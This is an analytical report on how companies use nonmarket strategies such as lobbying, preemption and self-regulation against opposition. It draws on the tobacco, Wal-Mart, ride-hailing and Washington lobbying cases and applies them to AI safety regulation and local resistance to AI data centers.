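# How AI Companies Manage Opposition, and What That Predicts for Safety Regulation

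## How firms handle opposition through politics and law, and what regulatory capture means

Nonmarket strategy is what a firm does to shape the laws, officials, courts, communities and public opinion around its business, rather than to compete for customers. AI companies have needed a lot of it since about 2024, as towns have fought the data centers that train and run their models and legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed binding safety rules. These rules impose legal duties concerning severe AI risks, with penalties for violations, and usually target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. How these companies respond affects which rules pass, how strict they are and how well they are enforced. Other industries faced similar pressure long before AI, and most of the terms for describing it come from studies of railroads, airlines,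 chemicals and drugs.

The economist David Baron did much to define the field in the 1990s. His 1995 article for managers, *The Nonmarket Strategy System* (MIT Sloan Management Review), describes a firm's surroundings outside the market in terms of issues, the institutions that decide them, the interests with a stake in them and the information each party holds. In politics, unlike in the market, votes matter more than dollars, and rivals may lobby together even though they may not fix prices together. A favorable law benefits every firm it covers, including those that paid nothing toward the lobbying, so each firm is tempted to let the others lobby. Baron treated the regulatory system as something that firms help to write, whereas competitive analysis usually takes it as given.

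The term is neutral. One of Baron's main examples is Levi Strauss, the clothing company, which set standards for working conditions at its more than 700 foreign suppliers and decided to withdraw from China over human rights. These decisions were costly, and some executives accepted the expense on principle while others did so to protect the brand. An outsider could not have told which motive was at work, and the same is true of AI companies that adopt voluntary safety commitments.

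### The main tools

- Lobbying works largely by supplying information. Baron's article in MIT Sloan Management Review separates technical information, about what a policy would do, from constituency information, about what it would do to the voters an official answers to.
- Preemption is a higher level of government overriding the laws of a lower one. A company that faces strict laws in several states can ask Congress for a single federal law to replace them.
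- Venue shifting moves a dispute to the legislature, agency, court, level of government or forum where the company expects a better result.
- A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a community money, jobs or limits on harm, usually in return for support or approval.
- Forestalling self-regulation means voluntary standards that firms adopt to make a binding rule less likely or less strict.
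- Litigation can overturn, narrow or delay a rule, and the threat of a lawsuit can make officials more cautious before they write one.
- Election spending helps friendly candidates and warns the others. Baron (1999) modeled firms that support legislators according to how they vote. In the United States much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.
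- A front group presents itself as independent or grassroots while an industry funds or runs it, so the industry's arguments reach the public from a source that people trust more.

The effect of federal preemption depends almost entirely on whether the federal law sets a ceiling, which bars states from going beyond the federal rule, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws survive. If a state requires outside audits of AI developers and Congress then requires only that developers publish a safety plan, the audit requirement would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. A strict enough ceiling could still raise standards in most states, but preemption has often weakened regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe it as a favorite deregulatory tool of the George W. Bush administration. They also cite two federal banking agencies that, in the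 1990s and early 2000s, stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders.

### Which response a firm chooses

In a 1991 article, the management scholar Christine Oliver set out a widely used scale of how organizations respond to outside pressure, from the most passive response to the most active. A firm can acquiesce by doing what people ask. It can compromise by bargaining for part of what it wants, as in a community benefit agreement. It can avoid the pressure by hiding its noncompliance or moving out of reach, for example by building the data center in another county. It can defy the pressure by refusing or going to court. Or it can manipulate the pressure by trying to change the demand or the people making it, which in Oliver's scale includes ordinary lobbying.

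Oliver tied these choices to five groups of conditions. The table follows the summary in *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022), a blog post about her article.

| Condition | Compliance is likelier when | Resistance is likelier when |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | conforming makes the firm more legitimate or more efficient | conforming brings little of either |
| Constituents | the firm depends on whoever applies the pressure | several groups make conflicting demands |
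| Content | the demand fits the firm's own goals | the demand conflicts with those goals or limits the firm's discretion |
| Control | the law backs the demand, or other firms already conform | enforcement is weak and few others conform |
| Context | the future is uncertain and firms have close ties to one another | the future is predictable and ties are loose |

Roughly, Oliver expects acquiescence or compromise when a firm depends heavily on whoever makes a demand and the law backs the demand. As dependence and coercion weaken, she expects avoidance, then defiance or manipulation. The blog post disagrees with her on two points. A practice that spreads voluntarily should put less pressure on holdouts than she supposed, and uncertainty may lead firms to try something new, whereas she expected them to copy one another. The second objection seems important for AI, where hardly anyone can say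 what the technology or the law will look like in three years. Large companies also combine responses, for instance by complying with a state law while paying for a campaign to override it.

Oliver's conditions give a direction but no way to weigh one response against another. A simple decision rule does that. A firm prefers the response with the lowest expected total:

cost of the response + (probability of the rule × cost of the rule)

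In a hypothetical case, a proposed rule would cost a company 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. If the company does nothing, its expected cost is 0.6 × 100 = 60. A voluntary standard would cost 15 and halve the chance of passage to 30%, for an expected total of 15 + (0.3 × 100) = 45, so the company would adopt the standard rather than do nothing. Now suppose it could instead run a lobbying campaign that costs 10 and leaves the chance of passage at 60%, but weakens the rule so that it costs only 50. The expected total is then 10 + (0.6 × 50) = 40, lower than either alternative. A company can therefore do better by letting a weaker bill pass than by trying to stop it.

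The rule's chance of passing also matters. If the original rule had only a 10% chance, the expected cost would be 10 for doing nothing and 15 + 5 = 20 for adopting the voluntary standard, so the company would do nothing. With these numbers, the standard is worth adopting only when the rule's chance of passing is above 30%. The calculation is crude, because executives do not know the probabilities and some may want to reduce a risk whether or not a law is coming. But it predicts that companies should make more voluntary commitments when legislation looks likely than when it doesn't.

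In the model from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), citizens who want a rule must bear the cost of entering politics to get it. They do so only if the rule would improve enough on what the industry already does. Firms can therefore keep them out of politics by improving their own conduct just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble, which leaves citizens better off. Maxwell and his co-authors used membership in conservation groups to measure the regulatory threat, and found that firms cut toxic releases more where membership had grown. The measure is imperfect, since places with many conservationists may also have customers who pay extra for clean products.

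The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the textbook case of industry self-regulation. After toxic gas from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the mid-1980s, a survey by the industry's American trade association found that the public trusted chemical companies about as much as tobacco and nuclear power firms. The association then made voluntary health, safety and environmental codes a condition of membership. Thomas Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) lists holding off excessive government intervention among the program's key aims.

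Making the codes a condition of membership dealt with the temptation to let others pay. In the invented example, suppose ten firms face the rule and nine adopt the standard. If that alone brings the likelihood down to 33%, the tenth firm expects to lose 33 by staying out and 45 by joining, and each of the others can do the same sum. If one holdout spoils the effect and leaves the likelihood at 55%, all ten have a reason to join. Experiments on voters, activists and government officials suggest that unanimity does matter. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and that the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. (Their title uses "preempt" loosely, to mean forestall.)

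Whether the public loses by this is disputed. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that it probably doesn't, because citizens who find the voluntary effort inadequate have saved their political resources and can still press for a law. His argument holds only if they can tell when an effort is inadequate. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they can, since modest programs reduced demand for regulation among activists and officials as well as ordinary voters. Outsiders may find a voluntary AI safety standard even harder to judge than a cut in chemical emissions.

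But Lyon also points out that an industry has more reason to fight a bill, and less reason to regulate itself, if it expects the government to offer subsidies and a voluntary program once the bill is defeated. Something like this happened in 1993, when the Clinton administration gave up on an energy tax and offered subsidies and voluntary programs instead.

Firms sometimes push for a rule because they will profit from it, and such a rule can still benefit the public. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but by the 1980s CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. In 1988 the company volunteered to stop making them by 1999, and in 1990 governments tightened the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. DuPont had a substantial lead in substitutes and gained more than any other firm. In terms of the decision rule, the cost of regulation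 had become negative, so DuPont did best by making regulation more likely. Lyon thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition.

### What counts as capture

George Stigler, the Chicago economist behind the most influential theory of regulation, saw profit like DuPont's as nearly the whole purpose of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." A politically strong industry can seek cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, restrictions on substitute products, or government help in fixing prices. Subsidies are less attractive than barriers to entry, because new firms arrive to claim a share of the money. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk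 line since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses only a little and would have to spend time finding out about it, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

The evidence for the theory was weaker than its fame suggests. Stigler found that states where railroads carried freight over longer distances allowed heavier trucks, and took this to mean that railroads fought trucks only where the two competed. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay a simpler explanation: thinly populated states have long freight hauls, and heavy trucks are less dangerous there. Within a decade the federal government had begun to deregulate airlines and trucking, which was hard to reconcile with a theory based on entry barriers. Industries were also fighting new environmental and consumer rules that they clearly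 had not sought.

Later scholars therefore widened the idea. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Their definition covers both entry barriers and what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues apply the wider definition to AI and reduce it to two conditions, that a policy outcome is against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers produced it. This report uses "capture" in that sense from here on.

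Under the wider definition, a company's position on regulation can't by itself prove or rule out capture, because asking for strict rules looks suspicious on Stigler's model and asking for weak ones looks suspicious on the corrosive model. Critics have made the first charge against AI companies.

Industry influence alone is also weak evidence of capture. Regulators of a complicated technology need information that only the industry has, and a decision that draws on it may favor the industry and still be the best one available to the public. Almost any rule benefits someone, so the fact that a group gained from a rule doesn't show that it captured the regulator. Historians long described the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the spectrum to competitors as a favor to established broadcasters. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign of improper pressure in the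 record, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Accusations of capture are poor evidence as well. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the groups that had failed to get their way were more likely to call the process captured.

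Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof. Someone alleging capture should state what the public interest is in a way others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move. They accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, because they think false alarms are the bigger problem now.

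The public interest is the hardest part to define for AI; the 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging capture against statutes, so that it means policy that puts the industry's interests ahead of what the legislature intended. This test works reasonably well once an agency is enforcing a law, but it helps much less when the dispute is over what the law should say, as in most of the AI cases so far.

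Capture also comes in degrees. In another invented example, a rule brings the public benefits of 100 at a cost of 40. If industry influence destroys 30 of that value, the public is still 30 ahead, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If it destroys 70, the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one, and they would call the capture strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare. An advantage for large firms also does not prove that a rule leaves the public worse off. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts that the cost of proving new drugs safe and effective weighs most on small innovators, and that the compliance costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit, though both sets of rules may well make the public safer on balance.

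Comparing the AI cases of 2024 to 2026 requires the same four facts about each: the rule or threat, the company's first response, its fallback if that failed, and the outcome. Oliver's scale names the responses, and the decision rule suggests why a company might move from one to another. The fallback is often more informative than the first response, because a company that can no longer stop a rule has to decide which parts of it are worth fighting. The outcome includes the final text, penalties and enforcement, as well as whether a bill passed. The comparison treats companies that ask for regulation the same way as companies that fight it. If a company lobbies hard and the public still gets a sound rule, the lobbying counts as influence rather than capture.

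## Evidence from other industries: tobacco, Wal-Mart, ride-hailing and Washington lobbying

Tobacco, retail and ride-hailing companies all met organized local opposition before AI companies did, but the evidence about them is uneven. Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal documents public, so their aims are on record. There are good statistics on what Wal-Mart did, but very little evidence of what its managers were thinking. Research on ride-hailing is mostly case histories, while research on Washington lobbying covers many industries at once.

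### Tobacco: from city halls to state capitols

American cities and counties have adopted some of the country's strongest tobacco rules, often well before their states did. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason may be that voters' wishes count for more against lobbying and campaign money at the local level.

People in the industry saw it much the same way. "We could never win at the local level," said Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. He said the industry's first priority was to move the issue to the federal government, or at least to the states. In a 1994 internal document, Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote that the company didn't mind how the preemption language was worded but was "dead serious" about getting it in all 50 states. Both quotations appear in Americans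 for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017), a campaign sheet that selects the most damaging lines. But MMWR's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also cites internal documents as evidence that preemptive state laws were an industry priority.

The tobacco industry sought fairly weak state smoking laws that barred cities from going further, much as federal preemption bars states from doing so. Some of these laws also overrode existing local ordinances. In public, the industry argued that business owners should decide for themselves and that local bans would hurt restaurants and bars. It mattered that the laws barred stricter local rules explicitly, because courts were much less willing to find preemption where a statute only implied it.

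More than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption at the peak in the 1990s, and 23 still did in March 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. These totals don't show the large differences between subjects. Chakraborty and colleagues tracked three kinds of preemption from 1999 to 2021, and the following state counts are based on their dates.

| What cities could not regulate | Preempted at some point | Throughout | Ended by 2021 | Began after 1999, still in force |
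|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking in workplaces | 18 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Young people's access to tobacco | 21 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Licensing of tobacco sellers | 13 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

Almost all repeals of preemption concerned workplace smoking, perhaps because secondhand smoke bothered voters who had no other interest in tobacco policy. Preemption was still spreading in other areas of tobacco policy. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* reports that the number of states with preemption in their laws on the minimum age for buying tobacco recently rose from 19 to 26.

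Preemption reduced local lawmaking. In Chakraborty and colleagues' statistical model, about 0.37 fewer localities per state passed workplace smoking laws in a given year when preemption was in force. The result was weaker when they used the share of localities instead of the number (p = 0.064). In Illinois, 2 localities passed workplace laws during preemption and 27 did after its repeal. In Louisiana, none did during preemption and 21 did after. In Nevada and Rhode Island, no locality passed one at any point. Legislatures probably repeal preemption when opinion is already turning against smoking, so repeal probably didn't cause all of the later increase. Preemption also didn't stop local action altogether. Cities that could not regulate workplaces banned smoking in parks or near transit stops, and some that could not regulate sales to minors added rules on e-cigarettes.

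Preemption was one of several aims the tobacco industry pursued. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of the industry's political activity, ranks the outcomes tobacco companies have sought when governments propose controls. They prefer to defeat a proposal and, failing that, to delay or weaken it. They also try to prevent future legislation, and once a rule is in place they try to overturn it or get around it. In Uzbekistan in 1994, for example, British American Tobacco used self-regulation to forestall a law, managing to replace planned legislation with a voluntary advertising code.

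Tobacco comes closer than most industries to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. The public interest in less smoking is easy to state and measure, policy moved away from it, and the documents show the industry's intent. But they can't show how many legislatures would have passed the same laws without the industry's help.

Moving to a higher level of government doesn't always produce a weaker rule, though. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) recounts how carmakers first opposed California's emissions limits in the 1960s, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California seek a waiver. Food manufacturers lobbied for preemption of state nutrition labels around 1990 and got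 it, along with tough federal rules that states could enforce. But when Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food took effect, Congress replaced it within a month with a far weaker federal standard.

### Wal-Mart: the proposal as a cheap test

Between 1998 and 2005, Wal-Mart proposed 1,599 new stores in the United States. People protested against 563 of them (35%), and the company opened only about 35% of those. These figures imply it opened roughly 81% of the rest.

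This is odd if both sides know their own strength. In models with full information, including one by David Baron and Daniel Diermeier, protests should be rare mistakes: a company that is bound to lose gives in beforehand, and activists who are bound to lose don't bother. Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010), in *Trouble in Store*, argue that neither side knows. They borrow a simple condition for when people will organize:

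b > k × c

Here b is the shared benefit of stopping the store, k is the number of participants needed and c is the cost to each. Whether a town meets the condition depends partly on what hundreds of residents believe about one another, which Wal-Mart can't observe from its headquarters.

Ingram and his co-authors tested whether Wal-Mart could have predicted which proposals would draw protests. Their own model, which used community characteristics such as politics, education and population, classified 70% of proposals correctly, compared with 65% for predicting "no protest" every time. It identified only 192 of the 563 protests, and yearly versions of the model became no more accurate over the period.

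So the company proposes a store to find out whether people will protest, which the researchers call a "test for protest". They estimate that a proposal, including studies of traffic, noise and so on, costs around $150,000, while building a store costs more than $10 million. Suppose a store would be worth $3 million to the company and a fight with protesters would cost $4 million. If people protest 35% of the time and the company withdraws whenever they do, a proposal is worth (0.65 × 3) − 0.15 = $1.8 million on average. The company should therefore propose the store, even though it will have to give up about a third of the time. If the store were worth $6 million, the company would do better to open it despite the protest.

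The results fit this account quite well:

- Holding other factors at their averages, a protest reduced the chance of opening by 64%.
- If an organization led the protest, the chance fell by a further 23%.
- If another municipality in the same state had capped the size of stores, a protest cut the chance by a further 14%.
- Protests were less effective against stores far from existing Wal-Marts, which are more profitable because they take fewer customers from the company's other stores.

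Protests seem to have mattered because they showed that a town could organize at all. Their form, whether a petition, a zoning fight or a lawsuit, made no measurable difference. Successful protests nearby also made a store less likely to open, even if nobody had protested against that store.

Wal-Mart was large enough to fight every protest to discourage the next one. Ingram and colleagues think it preferred to leave quietly because a long public fight might have united scattered local groups in a national movement. They found only 13 reports of its withdrawals in the national press, about 2% of the total. When Wal-Mart opened a store after a protest, it gave an average of $1,886 more to local causes such as Little League, a statistically significant but very small concession.

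The data are observational, and protesters don't choose their targets at random. The study weights the cases to make protested and unprotested proposals comparable, which works only if the weighting includes every important factor. Much of the protest data comes from Sprawl-Busters, an activist group, although dropping the 10% of its reports that lacked confirmation changed little. It seems harder to correct for proposals that met no protest and then died quietly, because they might appear in no database or newspaper. If there were many of these, the study overstates the effect of protest. The "test" is also an inference from behavior, since no internal document in the study describes such a policy.

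### Ride-hailing: operate first, legalize later

Wal-Mart asked for permission first and often withdrew when people objected, while Uber and Lyft started service before asking, if they asked at all. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title term for companies that go into a business counting on getting the law changed.

The strategy usually begins with a reading of the law that favors the company. Most cities limited the number of taxis and set their fares, so ride-hailing companies said they weren't taxi companies. They then grew fast, hoping to become too popular to ban before regulators could act. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. When regulators acted, the companies called on their users for support. They also used ordinary lobbyists throughout.

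After Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users in the state the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and several weeks later Uber had a temporary permit. When New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every ride. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. However, the city imposed a cap in 2018.

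Barry and Pollman think the strategy needs a product that can add users quickly, a direct channel to those users, and appeal to both affluent people and people with sympathetic stories. It also depends on the penalties, because a company can treat a civil fine as a cost of doing business but not a prison term for its executives. Some states make unlicensed money transfer a felony, and mobile-payment companies have been more careful there. The strategy works better when the rules are local, because a company can choose where to fight and can lose in some places. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened in the surrounding suburbs and used them to put pressure on the city.

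After beating or wearing down many cities, the companies turned to the states. By May 2017, 37 states had overridden some or all local authority over ride-hailing, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017). The institute's count for that August was 33 states with explicit preemption and seven with partial preemption, according to Mobility Lab, a transport research group. Tobacco companies had needed over a decade to reach similar numbers. In the best-known case, Uber and Lyft left Austin after the city required fingerprint checks of drivers, then returned once Texas passed a statewide law that overrode the city's rules.

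In Oregon, by contrast, a bill to legalize ride-hailing statewide and override Portland's rules was moving ahead until it came out that Uber had used a program to evade regulators. The program showed them fake cars and canceled their rides, and its discovery effectively killed the bill.

It is harder to tell whether these laws hurt the public than it is with smoking. Supporters of statewide rules argued that drivers would have trouble picking up passengers in two cities with different requirements. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute did not find this decisive, since it wasn't clear that local rules had slowed the industry's growth much. *How Uber and Lyft Prevent Cities From Protecting Drivers and Communities*, by the National Employment Law Project, which advocates for workers, compares the campaign to those of the tobacco and gun industries. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*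 (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) calls the outcome "challenger capture", because a newcomer rather than an established industry largely got the rules it wanted. It finds that Uber mobilized both riders and drivers, and that drivers gained less. This is good evidence that Uber had influence, but it is less clear that the outcome was capture, since riders plainly liked the service. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) even argues that companies that break the rules first can create openings for democratic feedback.

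Another reason for caution is that this literature is built on famous companies, and startups that tried the same thing and went out of business mostly don't become case studies.

### Lobbying: who wins in Washington

A random sample avoids that problem. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, sampled 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington and followed them between 1999 and 2002, whether or not the lobbying had any effect. The side with more resources was only slightly more likely to win. Policy didn't change on most of the issues, and the side defending existing policy had a large advantage.

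Money probably still matters in lobbying. Business accounted for about 78% of disclosed lobbying spending in 2012, according to figures that Barry and Pollman cite, and companies presumably get something for the billions of dollars they spend. Issues in Washington often have wealthy interests on both sides, so their efforts partly cancel out. Existing policy also reflects earlier fights, which the wealthier side may have won, and a study of attempts to change policy won't measure that advantage.

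Big spenders have won some campaigns and lost others. In San Francisco in 2015, television advertising against a proposed limit on short-term rentals exceeded advertising for it by more than 120 to 1, and Airbnb, which opposed the limit, won by 10 points. The same year, a group in Ohio spent over $20 million on a marijuana initiative that would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow the crop for recreational use, and lost. Car dealers and their employees gave more than $15 million to state and local candidates in the 2011–2012 election cycle, while Tesla, which wanted to sell cars without dealers, gave $500. Tesla later won in several states after hiring its own lobbyists.

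Business does better once a law reaches an agency. Before a US agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared the drafts and final versions of more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 comments on them. The agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. This shows that business influenced the rules, but it doesn't by itself show that business had captured the agencies.

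The two results can be reconciled because Baumgartner's team studied whether policy changed in disputes that involved lobbyists, often on several sides, while the Yackees studied the details of mostly obscure rules, where a company may be the only party that has read the draft closely. Lobbying seems to work best when it defends existing policy or shapes technical details that few others are watching.

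### What to test on AI companies

The first prediction is that AI companies that lose in the states will go to Congress, as tobacco and ride-hailing companies that lost in cities went to the states. But a tobacco company could work on one legislature at a time and keep what it won, whereas AI companies would have to win in Congress, where most proposals fail. Congress also rarely preempts state rules without writing a federal rule to replace them, as Fu and Phillips-Robins found. However, a model developer that serves the whole country has a better argument for uniform rules than the tobacco industry had for uniform rules on smoking in restaurants.

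If data center developers behave like Wal-Mart, they should withdraw early where residents organize and nearby towns have already passed restrictions, and fight for the sites they value most. But developers may find it harder than Wal-Mart did to give up a site, because a data center needs so much electricity that there may not be another suitable site nearby. More of these projects may therefore resemble the remote, profitable stores that Wal-Mart opened despite protest.

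Like Uber, AI companies can send a message about a bill directly to millions of users. But a rule that requires an audit or a safety framework would not take anyone's chatbot away, so users seem unlikely to send 20,000 emails opposing it. User campaigns seem likely only against rules that would delay, restrict or raise the price of a product. The size of the penalty should matter too, since a company has little reason to wait for permission if the fine is small relative to its revenue.

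Preemption laws tend to last. Eleven states kept theirs on workplace smoking for all 23 years that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, even as the health evidence accumulated. A federal ceiling on state AI laws might last as long, which would be a serious problem if it were based on a poor guess about the technology. But a single visible AI disaster could change opinion much faster than decades of lung disease did.

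The lobbying research suggests watching what happens after a bill passes, because a company that couldn't stop a law may still win favorable definitions, thresholds and reporting forms from the agency that writes them. The Yackees' result may not apply if AI rules draw more attention than the obscure ones they studied, or if rival developers ask the agency for opposite things. It is also uncertain which side the bias toward existing policy will help, since it protects the companies only until a state passes a safety law and then protects that law.

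## Local opposition to data centers and the use of community benefit agreements

Data centers offer the first test of these predictions, because a company can't build one without dealing with the people who live nearby. A data center is a building full of servers, with cooling equipment and backup generators. Those built for AI can take up hundreds of acres, and a typical one uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. Most need zoning approval or permits from a city or county, so a few local officials can hold up a project worth billions of dollars.

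### Why towns object

Power bills are among the most common complaints. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 38% of Americans said data centers increase home energy costs and only 6% saw a positive effect. Utilities often spread the cost of new plants and lines over all their customers, unless regulators put data centers in a separate rate class. *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (LeRoy, 2026) reports a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that this practice cost consumers on the grid serving 13 mid-Atlantic, Midwestern and Southern states $4.2 billion in 2024.

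Other research suggests that data centers have contributed less to rising electricity rates. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that attributed rate increases between 2019 and 2024 largely to the cost of poles and wires, along with storms, wildfires and gas prices. It also cites consultants who found that data centers cover the cost of serving them. But the Berkeley figures stop in 2024, before the regional grid began paying 833% more for the capacity it reserves for peak demand. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* attributes part of that increase to data centers in Virginia.

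Water use varies with the cooling system. A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people, while one with closed-loop cooling recirculates its water and may need very little. Neighbors also complain about noise from the cooling units and exhaust from diesel generators.

Tax breaks make data centers harder to accept. LeRoy, who directs the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, estimates that state exemptions cost Georgia $2.5 billion a year, Virginia $1.9 billion and Texas $1 billion. A town can't expect many jobs in return, because a finished data center employs an average of 157 permanent workers.

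Residents often learn about these terms late, if at all. Of the 31 Virginia communities with data centers, 25 had signed confidentiality agreements, according to a count that LeRoy cites. When Koyama and colleagues used a language model to sort arguments on Reddit, 42.8% of those against data centers concerned power, water and other resources, and 34.2% concerned siting and secrecy. The second figure suggests that a company with a quiet, water-efficient design could still face opposition, although Reddit users aren't a representative sample of people who live near data centers.

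### How many projects opposition has stopped

The most widely quoted count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, which sells intelligence to AI and technology companies. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* is a summary that advertises a paid report, and a firm that sells information about political risk has some reason to count generously. Data Center Watch's totals also combine canceled and delayed projects. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, which counted only cancellations. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025.

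| Period | Compiler and measure | Projects | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | not given | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | not given | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
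| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae, canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

The last two rows measure different things, so they don't show that opposition eased over the summer. The number of opposition groups on Data Center Watch's list did level off. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later (Fortune, 2026), but only to 843 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

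Cancellation is much rarer than delay. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports that Heatmap Pro, another research service, found 25 cancellations in 2025 and six in 2024. Companies were still building at a record pace in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported in Vincent's *CBRE* (2026). Opposition hasn't stopped the boom, but it has changed where and when companies build, and probably what it costs them.

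Voters have been more hostile to data centers than councils have. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* counts the local measures decided that year through mid-November, most of them on November 3, and 46 of the 47 results limited development. In June, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a ban on data centers. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted to require a referendum before the city offers a developer any tax incentive. Towns that hold these votes are probably not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry.

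The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. The measure would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing, but it wouldn't have affected the data center that the city had already approved. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to reading the result as a verdict on data centers (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). The measure's supporters blamed its defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

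Governments have also begun to act before a developer proposes a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviews 42 local measures, of which 33 are from 2026 and 14 are moratoriums. Officials usually justify a moratorium by saying that the zoning code doesn't mention data centers and they need time to write rules. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, pausing permits for large new data centers for up to a year.

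### What companies do before they offer money

Developers usually act before any opposition forms, by asking officials to sign confidentiality agreements and applying through a company whose name residents won't recognize. They have a commercial reason to do this, since landowners raise their prices when they know the buyer is a large technology company. But the secrecy can also cover the site's water use, power use and operator, which residents need to know to decide whether to object.

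Many towns are short of money, and developers and their allies tell local officials that a data center is the way to pay for schools and fire engines. This argument often works. In Henry County, Indiana, over 80% of the messages one commissioner received were against a data center, according to documents obtained by an opposition group, but he and a colleague outvoted the third commissioner to approve the rezoning. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) found that developers increasingly keep the public at a distance while they court local leaders.

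A company can replace the public hearing, where anyone can speak and the comments go on the record, with a forum it helps to run. Jackson and Totoni describe meetings where residents had to write their questions on cards, and "meet-and-greets" in Texas where a former state senate candidate found she could neither make a point nor learn anything.

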